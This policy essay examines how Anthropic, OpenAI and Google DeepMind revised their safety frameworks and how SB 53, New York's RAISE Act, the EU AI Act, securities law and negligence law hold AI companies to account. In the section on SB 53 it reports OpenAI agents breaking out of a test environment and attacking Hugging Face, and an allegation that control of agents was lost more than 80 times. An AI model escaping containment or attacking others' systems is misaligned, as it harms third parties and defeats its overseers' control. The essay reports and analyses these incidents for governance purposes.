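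Anthropic did publish a sabotage risk report for its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, and the report covered some of the same material. Anthropic had promised such reports when it launched the previous model, because it expected that it would become hard to judge whether a model had crossed the threshold. That earlier promise makes the change look less like an attempt to avoid the requirement, but after February no rule required Anthropic to make the full case.

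Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* lists other provisions that Anthropic removed, including the fourfold testing interval and the sections on nuclear weapons and cyberattacks. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic did not explain why it removed those dangers. The company had also promised in 2023 to manage its finances so it could afford a pause, and Mowshowitz worries that without such preparations it would not seriously consider one. By version 3.4, the definition of a catastrophe no longer included a number of deaths.

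### Four revisions in four months

Between April and July 2026, Anthropic revised the policy four more times. One of these revisions, version 3.2, clearly tightened the policy at the end of April by allowing the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers.

Version 3.3, in May, changed the higher weapons threshold. Version 3.0 required a weapon capable of damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. The current text requires only comparable damage, which makes the threshold easier to cross. But it also requires the model to substitute for one of a small number of leading specialists, which may make it harder to cross. Nobody can tell which effect is larger without testing a model against both versions.

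The other two revisions dealt with the research threshold. In April, version 3.1 made clear that Anthropic meant a doubling of the rate of progress, not of researchers' productivity. On its updates page, Anthropic called this a clarification that did not significantly change the policy's substance. Anthropic also played down the revision in the policy's changelog, but there it added a point missing from the updates page, that the revision "involves some substantive changes" to better reflect the company's intent.

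In July, Anthropic decided in version 3.4 that AI tools would not cross the threshold if they only kept AI progress from slowing down. For example, if the pace of progress would have halved without the tools, but they kept it at its old level, they would have doubled it compared with what it would otherwise have been. Anthropic decided that this would not count because such a trend might simply continue rather than accelerate. It admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

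That revision took effect on 8 July, a week before the date the August Risk Report covered. The timing looks bad because Anthropic put its own research speed-up at just below 2 in that report, but the change probably did not affect the verdict. The revision excludes cases in which AI has only offset a slowdown, whereas METR's figures suggest that Anthropic's progress would have sped up slightly even without AI.

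The baseline could matter more. In February it was the average pace of progress from 2018 to 2024, which anyone could try to estimate. By July, progress also had to be double the pace of Anthropic's best extended period without much help from AI, which can be a considerably higher bar. Anthropic could keep the word "double" while substantially changing how much progress it took to reach the threshold, much as JPMorgan halved its measured risk without changing the office's formal limit.

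Version 3.4 also reduced the number of people Anthropic had to show its fully unredacted Risk Reports, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people. In return, it required Anthropic to disclose in general terms when it redacted the public version. Employees are now less likely to notice a misleading redaction, although outsiders get a little more information.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

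In its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI rated each danger as low, medium, high or critical. The company could release a model only if the danger was medium or lower after safeguards, and could continue developing it only if the danger was high or lower. It also promised to rerun its tests whenever effective compute doubled.

In April 2025 OpenAI replaced these ratings with the High and Critical levels it uses now, which describe what a model can do before safeguards. OpenAI can release a model that reaches High if it considers the safeguards adequate. This is similar to the old rule, which let OpenAI release a dangerous model if safeguards lowered its rating to medium, but the company no longer has to defend that lower rating. OpenAI also dropped the doubling interval and removed persuasion from the dangers that could stop a release.

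OpenAI had reason to expect that the High level would soon apply to its models. Two months before the revision, it had warned that they were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Three months after the revision, ChatGPT agent became the first product it treated as High.

The most controversial addition allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another company releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the competitor. These conditions are useful, especially the public acknowledgement, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

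Changes to the framework go through the same process as release decisions, so the chief executive or a delegate has the final say. OpenAI published a list of the 2025 changes and the reasons for them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that the company had also reduced its commitment to test fine-tuned versions of its models (those given extra training for a particular purpose), and that the list omitted this change.

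In September 2026, OpenAI declared that the model Astra had reached the Critical level of its existing framework, without waiting to finish the latest rewrite, announced in August.

In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of further training. Later versions promised regular testing without those figures. The three companies had chosen factors of two, four and six for much the same purpose, and all three have since dropped them. An outsider could have asked each company to justify its factor or adopt a stricter one, but three promises to test often enough are much harder to compare.

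Google DeepMind has also added requirements. In September 2025, it introduced a threshold for models that could manipulate people's beliefs on a large scale, five months after OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own framework. In April 2026, it added the lower Tracked Capability Levels. The company usually explains its revisions in posts signed by employees, but the signatures don't establish who approved the changes.

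In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of the measures might depend on other companies adopting similar ones. Anthropic had added a clause of this kind in October 2024, and OpenAI followed in April 2025. Within about six months, all three had given themselves room to respond to weaker safeguards elsewhere. They could therefore cite a careless release by a fourth company as an argument for doing less.

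Anthropic had rejected this reasoning in 2023. A footnote in version 1.0 ruled out using competitors' models to lower a model's safety level, because the fact that other models pose a danger "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to." That version allowed Anthropic to loosen the policy substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe, and only after consulting governments.

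### Which changes loosened the rules

Most revisions combined several changes, so calling a whole version weaker or stronger can be misleading. The table shows how the numbers changed in each revision and whether a model was already close to a threshold that the revision affected.

| Revision | Numbers before and after | Was a model close? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Pass mark of 50% and sixfold buffer dropped; three months became six | Not stated | Looser tests; new research threshold |
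| Anthropic, March 2025 | None | Yes, ASL-3 followed within two months | New weapons threshold; less planning ahead |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | None | Yes, ASL-3 followed in eight days | Looser security |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Fourfold interval dropped; two years of progress in one kept | Yes, for the lower research threshold | Looser safeguards; more reporting |
| Anthropic, April 2026 (3.1) | Still double | Possibly | Mostly clarification |
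| Anthropic, April 2026 (3.2) | None | Not relevant | Tighter oversight |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | None; the comparison with COVID-19 changed | Not stated | Mixed |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Still double, with an extra condition; all cleared staff became at least 200 | Yes, just below 2 | Narrower threshold; redactions disclosed |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Twofold interval dropped; progress in a fifth of the time added | Yes, for biology | Looser release rule |
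| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Sixfold interval dropped | Not stated | Looser testing schedule; new manipulation threshold |

All five revisions marked "yes" loosened or narrowed something, as we would expect if companies change thresholds when they become inconvenient. But companies also learn most about a rule's faults when they are about to apply it. Anthropic could not have known in 2023 how hard it would be to say what a doubling means. The pattern therefore suggests, but does not prove, that companies changed thresholds for convenience. It would be more reassuring if at least one company had made a threshold easier to cross as a model approached it.

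At Anthropic, the two executives who propose changes to the policy also apply its thresholds, so the board's approval is an important check. The board must also consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the changelog does not record how directors voted or whether anyone at the Trust objected. By contrast, when the NRC adopted its safety goals in 1986, two commissioners published separate views alongside the policy.

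### The promise that people relied on

The strongest complaint about version 3.0 is that many people had relied on the old promise, as Mowshowitz argues. Some may have taken a job at Anthropic or defended the company in public because they believed it would stop if it could not make a model safe, and they cannot easily reverse those decisions now. Replying that the company had always reserved the right to revise the policy would not fully answer them, because Williams and Freund write that Anthropic gave the impression that the commitment was binding and did not correct it.

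Mowshowitz's second objection is that nothing in the new policy stops Anthropic from releasing a finished model. The company has to make a strong argument for safety in only a few situations, and it decides whether its own argument is strong. An executive who badly wants to launch can usually find an argument that seems convincing. Under the old levels, the company at least had to do what it had promised or admit that it had not.

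Williams and Freund worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports. They also think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or board approval for every model above a certain capability. Such promises would not depend on what competitors do or on a good estimate of the risk.

### The case for withdrawing it

Anthropic (2026) gives three main reasons for the rewrite, the first being that thresholds turned out to be much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

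Second, Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but this mostly had not happened. Third, some of the safeguards it expected to need may be impossible for one company to put in place alone. Researchers at RAND, for example, consider security against the most capable states "currently not possible" without government help. Anthropic could have defined its future safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the point of having them.

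Karnofsky adds that rigid commitments can make a company less safe. The old policy led Anthropic to put a lot of effort into a few measures against the theft of model weights, and he worries that the company neglected ordinary security as a result. He also credits the policy with getting many different teams to cooperate on filters that make the models much harder to misuse, which he doubts would have happened otherwise.

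Williams and Freund describe another problem with the old arrangement. If crossing a threshold means very expensive safeguards or a pause, everyone involved has a reason to conclude that the model has not crossed it. Removing the penalty should make the company more honest, and there is some evidence that it does. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met its research threshold, when the policy did not require it to stop anything. But lower stakes do not guarantee candour, since in August, also with no pause at stake, Anthropic told the public "less than a factor of 2" and left out its doubts.

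Williams and Freund viewed the rewrite more favourably after studying it. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they think admitting this is better than keeping a promise the company would break. The alternative, using the clause about competitors, would have tempted Anthropic to argue that each model added little risk.

This is a good argument for changing the policy, but it does not answer the complaint about trust. If a company makes a promise, benefits from it for more than two years and withdraws it before keeping it becomes a burden, people should give its next promise less weight, even if withdrawing was the right decision. They can reasonably give more weight to actions that put the company at a disadvantage at the time, such as the delay in training that Anthropic announced in November.

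### One person takes responsibility

In February, Karnofsky took the unusual step of writing publicly, in his own name, that he took significant responsibility for the change and had been pushing for it for about a year. He explained what he thought was wrong with the old policy, including some of his own earlier judgements, and said he was glad about the new one rather than reluctantly accepting it.

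This meets part of Bovens's definition of accountability, because a named person explained the change in detail and critics could question his explanation. A signed explanation is much better than an unsigned changelog, and it makes it harder for the company to pretend later that the change was a technicality. Future readers can also check his predictions, such as his prediction that the new policy will reduce risk more effectively than the old one.

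But only the board, not Karnofsky, could approve the new policy. If critics question only the person who drafted it, the board may not have to explain its decision. Accepting responsibility can also do a leader little harm. President Kennedy's approval rating rose to 83% after he accepted responsibility for the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961.

Karnofsky's statement therefore increased accountability only modestly. It would have done more if the directors had also signed a statement explaining why they approved the revision and what would persuade them it was a mistake. The public would then know whom to ask if, for example, Anthropic released a model that the old policy would have stopped.

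### Showing the result under both rules

JPMorgan's investors eventually learned how much the new model had mattered because the bank published two risk estimates for the same quarter, $67 million under the new model and $129 million under the old one. AI companies could publish both results when they change a threshold. When Anthropic revised its research threshold in July 2026, it could have reported how close its latest models were to the threshold under both the old and new wording. If the conclusion was the same under both, critics would have had little to complain about. If it differed, the board would have had to explain why it preferred the new wording.

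The method also works for thresholds expressed in words. Evaluators could judge the same model against the old and new definitions of a weapons threshold and publish both conclusions. If a company deletes a threshold, the method works only if the company keeps applying it for a while, which is a good reason to require it to do so for one more reporting period.

Delaying changes would also help, because Anthropic may publish a new version of its policy on the day it takes effect, leaving outsiders no chance to object first. The NRC published its draft safety goals and tried them out for two years before adopting them. Two years would be far too slow for AI, but a company could give 30 days' notice before loosening a threshold and apply the old rule to models it had already begun to test. Stricter thresholds could take effect immediately.

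## Who answers in law and in public

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), signed in September 2025, requires AI companies to publicly justify material changes to their safety frameworks within 30 days after making them. SB 53 makes a company's own safety promises legally binding but lets the company decide what to promise. New York has adopted much the same approach. In the European Union, a regulator can also reject the promises as inadequate.

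### California's SB 53

The full duties of California's SB 53 apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a company must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the company defines its thresholds, applies safeguards and governs itself internally, but the law does not require a threshold to be numeric or strict.

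If the company breaks its own framework, the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. Nobody else can bring that claim. Suppose three companies each release a model with an uplift of 2.4:

- The first promised not to release anything above 2, so it has broken the law.
- The second promised not to release anything above 20, so it has complied.
- The third promised to "take uplift into account", and can say that it did.

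All three companies have exposed the public to the same danger, but only the one that promised the strictest limit faces a penalty. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise a company to raise its limit or leave the number out.

The penalty is also small, since a company just large enough to be covered by the law earns $1 million in under 18 hours. Damage to the company's reputation therefore probably matters more. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it wrote that companies would have to "be publicly accountable for the commitments made in their frameworks".

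Companies have some control over which commitments those are. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and continued to describe its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. OpenAI likewise has a Frontier Governance Framework alongside its older Preparedness Framework. A company that breaks a promise made only in its voluntary policy can argue that the law does not cover that promise. The attorney general could reply that the voluntary policy also counts as a framework, which SB 53 defines broadly as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". No court appears to have decided the question.

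SB 53 separately forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. The ban could cover a true statement that leaves out something important. Anthropic's "less than a factor of 2" would be a hard case, because the attorney general could point to the doubts in the private report, but Anthropic could answer that METR agreed the catastrophic risk was low.

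The rule on redactions may prove more useful. A company can black out trade secrets and security details, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. If something went wrong, an investigator could compare the full and public versions of a risk assessment.

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. An earlier draft, which a California Assembly committee analysed, set the casualty threshold at 100 people and would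 have required audits from 2030, but legislators halved the threshold and dropped the audits.

The definition leaves out some very large harms. A model that helped with 100 separate attacks, each killing 10 people, would contribute to 1,000 deaths, but no single attack would reach the definition's death threshold. The definition also uses the words "foreseeable and material" instead of a probability. OpenAI's definition of severe harm gives no probability either.

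The first serious test of SB 53, California's AI safety law, came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. About 700 AI agents joined the attack, Pho (2026) reports in the Mission Local article *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. SB 53 requires companies to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. But Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". Most of the law's definitions of such an incident require a death, an injury or catastrophic harm.

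One of the definitions requires no harm, only that a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. LawAI, a legal research organisation, therefore thinks it "far from clear" whether the attack triggered the reporting laws. OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway. It then asked California to toughen a law it had once opposed, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

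California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued in mid-November. The first page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older and more general laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance, neither of which specifies a number of deaths.

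Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". He also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered his subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these claims yet. Bonta wants an injunction as well as money, so the case could change how OpenAI tests its models. Under SB 53, a company that breaks its framework faces only a fine.

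The complaint shows how hard it is to hold individuals responsible. Bonta names two OpenAI organisations as defendants but no executives. He is also suing up to 100 "Does", placeholders for people or companies he may identify later. Investigators will also need detailed records to establish who approved what. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that state laws require companies to report incidents but don't specify what evidence they must keep or what investigation should follow.

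### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act originally went further than SB 53. As passed in June 2025, it would have barred a large developer from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of killing or seriously injuring at least 100 people or causing at least $1 billion of damage. A company could have broken that rule even if the model stayed within the company's own limits. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December only after legislators agreed to amend it.

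The amended Act, which takes effect in January 2027, drops the ban and largely follows SB 53, including its figures of 50 people and $1 billion. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, rather than the 15 days in SB 53. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers and can issue rules, so New York may eventually be able to demand stricter thresholds. Illinois has passed a similar law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

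*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, defends California's approach as a way to gather evidence. Companies know the most about the technology, so they design the safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and governments check their claims. This is reasonable while nobody knows the right threshold, but it works only if the government has enough staff and information to check those claims.

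CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that American bills all define catastrophic risk using figures of 50 to 100 deaths and $1 billion, whereas the EU's AI Act sets no number of deaths for systemic risk, its nearest equivalent. The Act does use a number to decide which models to cover. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of such models must assess and mitigate the risks.

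A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Under that chapter, a company must:

- define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one tier that the model has not reached;
- justify how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and allow a margin of safety;
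- go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable;
- assign responsibility for overseeing the risks, managing them, monitoring them and providing internal assurance.

The company must base its tiers on capabilities, and may add estimates of risk. It must also give the European Commission's AI Office its framework largely unredacted. The last duty in the list directly addresses the problem of many hands, because it separates the executives responsible for a risk from the people who check their work. But the code does not make these people personally liable, unlike Britain's rules for bankers, which can.

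Under the EU AI Act, as in California, a company can set a lax tier and keep to it, but the Act itself requires developers to mitigate systemic risks, so the Commission can still conclude that the tier was too high. It can demand changes, restrict a model or fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, 3% is $600 million, 600 times the maximum for one violation of SB 53.

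| Law | Who sets the threshold | Can the company pay for a lax threshold? | Can it pay for breaking its own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The company | No | Yes, up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The company | Not unless the new office issues stricter rules | Yes, up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | The company, subject to the Commission's judgement | Yes, in principle | Yes, if the breach means it managed the risk inadequately |

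### Anthropic's draft federal bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to prove its case to a federal judge, and no other agency could suspend a model.

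Critics objected to a company proposing the number at all. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) says they objected to letting technology firms "dictate acceptable body counts". TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) joked that killing 49 people "isn't really a problem". The joke is a little unfair, because a company that helped to kill 49 people could still face lawsuits and perhaps prosecution. A model capable of killing 49 people could usually kill 51 as well, so few decisions would depend on the exact figure.

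The figures in Anthropic's draft are close to those in SB 53, but they determine when the government may intervene rather than which dangers a company has to plan for. Suppose officials believe that releasing a model brings a 1-in-10 chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people within two years. SB 53 would require the company to address that risk in its framework. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge that the danger was imminent, and might well fail. Deleting "imminent" would help the department, but lowering the figure from 50 deaths to five would not.

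The more serious criticism concerned these other conditions. Shakeel Hashim, a journalist at Transformer, compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, and found that the draft would make it much harder to block a model. CFO Dive reports that the act would let the Commerce Department suspend a model based on the department's own written finding of an "imminent catastrophic risk". Like the draft, the act requires imminence, but the government could act first and defend its finding later. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said Anthropic's draft made him "viscerally angry".

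Anthropic's spokesperson defended the bill as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", and told TechSpot that it reflected proposals the company had promoted since June. But the June proposal would have let governments block models that pose a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", as quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. That sounds considerably broader than the bill's standard of an imminent risk that the government has to prove in court. One could still defend the narrower standard, because a clear test and an independent judge would make it harder for an administration to punish a company it disliked.

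Anthropic's draft would also have overridden some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of SB 53. After the criticism, Anthropic told lawmakers that its wording on this was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Stanciuc does not report that Anthropic offered to change the figures.

### What a prospectus can cost

A misleading sentence about a threshold could cost a company far more in a share offering than under SB 53. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue if a registration statement, which includes the prospectus, contained a materially false statement or was misleading because of something it omitted. They can sue the company, everyone who signed the document, the directors and the banks that sold the shares, without having to show that anyone intended to deceive them. An individual can escape liability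 by proving that they investigated reasonably and believed the statement, but the company cannot.

Suppose investors buy 100 million shares at $80 each, then learn that the company had concealed nearly crossing its risk threshold, and the price falls to $50. They could claim up to $3 billion, which is 3,000 times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53. The company could try to show that something else caused the fall.

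Three rules make careful wording particularly important here:

- American law usually protects a company's honest forecasts if it includes proper warnings, but the statutory protection does not cover initial public offerings. Anthropic based its November determination partly on a forecast and published it in exactly such an offering.
- In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. "We believe our model is below the threshold" could therefore be misleading if the company's central estimate was 1.97 out of 2 and it had serious doubts.
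- In a 2021 case against Alphabet, a federal appeals court held that a company can mislead investors by warning that a problem might occur when it already has.

The last rule may help to explain why Anthropic revised its prospectus to admit that it had already missed one acceleration.

Securities law compensates only shareholders, so people harmed by a model cannot sue under Section 11. If the share price rises after a company crosses a dangerous threshold, shareholders have no loss to recover either. Still, the law gives executives a strong personal reason to check what the company says about its own numbers.

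### The tugboats without radios

People harmed with a model's help could sue its developer for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. In 1928, the tugboats *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* lost two barges of coal in a gale off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio, so their captains missed weather reports that persuaded others to take shelter. Most tug owners did not supply radios either. In 1932 the appeals court still held the owners liable, and Judge Learned Hand wrote that "courts must in the end say what is required". Courts can therefore treat an industry's usual practice as evidence of reasonable care and still find the whole industry careless.

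An AI company could therefore lose a negligence case even if its threshold resembled its competitors' and its model had passed. The company that promised not to exceed an uplift of 20 would owe nothing under SB 53 for releasing a model at 2.4, but a jury could decide that 20 was unreasonably high. The jury could also ask why the company had left out a cheap filter, much as a British inspector would under ALARP. Negligence law is the main way an American court could punish a company for a lax threshold today.

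Similarly, American courts often let juries hear that a company ignored its own safety rules, but they generally do not treat those rules as the legal standard. Doing so would give companies a reason to write weak rules or none, as SB 53 does.

These cases can begin only after someone has suffered harm, and they would be hard to prove. A victim of a biological attack would have to show that the attackers would probably have failed without the model. The developer would blame the attackers, the customer who gave them access and any competitor whose model could have given the same help.

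A number can also make a company look callous. In a 1973 memo, Edward Ivey, an engineer at General Motors, estimated that deaths in fires after crashes cost the company $2.40 per car. He assumed 500 deaths a year, valued each at $200,000 and divided the total by 41 million cars. In 1999, after hearing about the memo, a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.9 billion to six people burned in a Chevrolet Malibu. The judge cut the award to about $1.2 billion. The economist Kip Viscusi later gave mock jurors invented cases about car safety and found that they tended to punish companies more heavily if the companies had weighed lives against costs. Placing a higher value on each life did not reduce the awards and even seemed to increase them.

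A risk threshold such as "no more than a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of killing 1,000 people" could provoke the same reaction. Capability thresholds are safer for companies because they are not stated in terms of deaths, which may be another reason companies prefer them.

Publishing a number therefore probably raises a company's legal exposure. The number helps most when the company was well below the limit, measured honestly and kept good records, because it can then show that it took care, but it hurts when the company exceeded the limit or hid doubts about the result. A company that made only a vague promise avoids much of this exposure, though a jury might ask why it never tried to estimate the risk. Legislators could improve the incentives by barring lawyers from presenting an honest, published estimate as proof of callousness, and by penalising false estimates much more heavily than SB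 53 does.

### Examiners with and without a duty to report

These laws don't work well if outsiders cannot see the evidence. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that evaluators such as METR have told Congress that many companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test. Anthropic and OpenAI have let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Amodei has made this practice one of his five principles for federal legislation.

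The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, also supports outside checks. On 3 December, Reuters reported in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor" that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. A company that misses this deadline breaks a promise to the president but does not break the law. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before those standards are settled.

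Who pays the auditors also matters. Anthropic's draft bill would let a company pay its own evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI warned that without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, the FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, report every year on whether AI auditors remain independent.

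An evaluator who finds something alarming may not be free to publish the evidence. Anthropic, for example, redacted parts of METR's assessment. SB 53 protects employees who tell the attorney general about serious dangers, but probably not a visiting evaluator employed by another organisation. Anthropic's draft would require evaluators to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. This duty is valuable because a confidentiality agreement could not easily override it, but the duty would not cover a misleading risk report about a danger several months away.

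Financial auditors have a broader duty that lawmakers could copy. If an auditor of an American public company finds a serious illegal act and management does not deal with it, the auditor reports to the board. The board then has one business day to inform the Securities and Exchange Commission. If the board fails to, the auditor must inform the commission, even if the auditor resigns. An AI evaluator could have the same duty whenever a company's public account of a threshold differed materially from its private one.

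In Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, says that outside evaluators cannot change companies' behaviour on their own. Among other things, she wants companies to be required to fix the faults evaluators find, and she wants a "clear allocation of responsibilities" so that the evaluations do not become a "checkbox exercise".

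### Enforcement by December 2026

By the first week of December 2026, no company was publicly known to have paid a penalty under SB 53. New York's law had not taken effect, and Congress had passed neither the FRONTIER Act nor Anthropic's bill. The European Commission had announced no fines since its powers over these models took effect on 2 August. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month.

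California's lawsuit was therefore the main public attempt to make an AI company answer in court for how it manages such risks. The lawsuit and the planned European investigations followed incidents in which AI agents escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' systems. No authority was publicly known to have acted against a company for exceeding a numeric threshold in its own framework or for setting one too high.
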